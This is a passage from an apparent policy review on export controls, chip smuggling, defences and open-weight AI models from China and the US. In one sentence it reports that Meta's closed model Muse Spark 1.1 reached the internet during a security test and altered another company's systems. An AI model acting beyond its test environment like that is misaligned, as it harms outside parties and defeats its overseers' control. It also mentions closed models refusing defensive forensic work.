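The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. It does not directly prohibit Americans from using a listed company's products. In July 2026, after Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of using the list in response to the alleged copying of American models, Uren thought it seemed certain that some Chinese companies would be added. By mid-November, officials had not added Moonshot.

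Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* predicts that adding Moonshot to the Entity List would deter American companies from using Kimi, and that the lost business might make Moonshot change its practices. Z.ai's case suggests that listing would have little effect on the models themselves. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, but the company still released two of the world's strongest open-weight models in 2026.

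Listing is also poorly suited to a dispute over copying. *Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that companies that allege copying should go to the US International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the market. Anthropic would then have to prove its case. Some specialists also doubt that copying explains much of K3's ability. Uren cites one of them, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has no obvious reason to defend Moonshot.

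Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints, the stages that everyone has to pass through. Controlling access to a closed model is possible but clumsy. In June, for example, Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it couldn't verify their nationalities in real time.

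The most obvious way to constrain Chinese open-weight models is to limit their developers' supply of advanced chips. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a lack of chips was holding China back. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek. Developers can partly compensate by using more efficient methods.

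The controls can also be evaded. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months before American authorities broke it up. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand as well as chips it obtained directly. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this kind of remote access to chips abroad on 16 November 2026.

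Chip controls can delay stronger models and give defenders more time, but they don't make a model harder to hijack or jailbreak.

Beijing has far more power over future releases, because it can order Moonshot to keep its weights private. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke discusses an October proposal for Chinese export controls on AI. She thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. Such controls would do more than any American measure to keep new Chinese models away from foreign criminals, but they would also take those models from the start-ups and research institutions that depend on them.

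### Stronger defences and domestic open models

Better security is the only measure in the table that helps against all three dangers, and it works whether an attacker uses a Chinese model, an American one or none. A company can install updates promptly, restrict what its agents may send, and require a person to approve sensitive actions.

Open-weight models can be part of that defence, as they were at Hugging Face. Uren explains that the company first tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) raises a similar concern and argues that governments should preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive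 tools can spread.

Many small organisations lack the staff to use such tools or install updates quickly. A government could probably do more to protect a rural clinic by paying someone to monitor its network at night than by testing a model the clinic has never used. But this help would cost money every year and would have to reach thousands of organisations, whereas a single test result is available to everyone.

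Support for domestic open models would give users an alternative to Chinese ones. An essay on American technological power in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't build advanced models and many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones, so they would turn to Chinese models if America stopped publishing open-weight ones. American companies already offer several open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam.

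An American open model would spare users the political bias that Chinese law requires, but it would need the same security tests. MacCarthy cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after putting the model on sale. It plans to publish the weights of a later version. MacCarthy thinks the US government's apparent decision to exclude open models from its voluntary review makes no sense.

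### How restrictions can make things worse

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that limiting access to open-weight models can reduce safety if users have no good alternative. Some would use the models secretly, others would turn to providers in countries with little oversight, and public institutions would depend more on foreign cloud companies. Regulators would then see less of what people were doing.

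Few countries could build their own models. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips used to run AI. For a government outside that group, a small downloadable model may be the only way to use AI without sending its data abroad.

His evidence that restrictions lead people to use banned models in secret is weaker. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But using ChatGPT against an employer's rules is quite different from obtaining a banned set of weights. Chip smuggling is better evidence of organised evasion, though a control that some people evade may still reduce total use, and smuggled chips cost more.

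Gomes's argument is much stronger against banning models that are already public than against testing new ones before release. If a government bans a public model, cautious users will give it up, criminals will keep their copies, and defenders may lose a useful tool. If testing leads a developer not to publish a dangerous model, there are no copies to circulate illegally unless someone steals the weights.

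Gomes would prefer to control the chips that run the models. A chip could keep a verifiable record of its work and block very large jobs that lack such a record. An international body, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, could oversee the system. This might catch large-scale misuse even after someone had removed a model's safeguards. But Gomes acknowledges that millions of chips without these features are already in use, and that recording what computers do could also help governments spy on their citizens. Even if governments agreed on such a system soon, it would do little about the models that attackers can run on today's chips.
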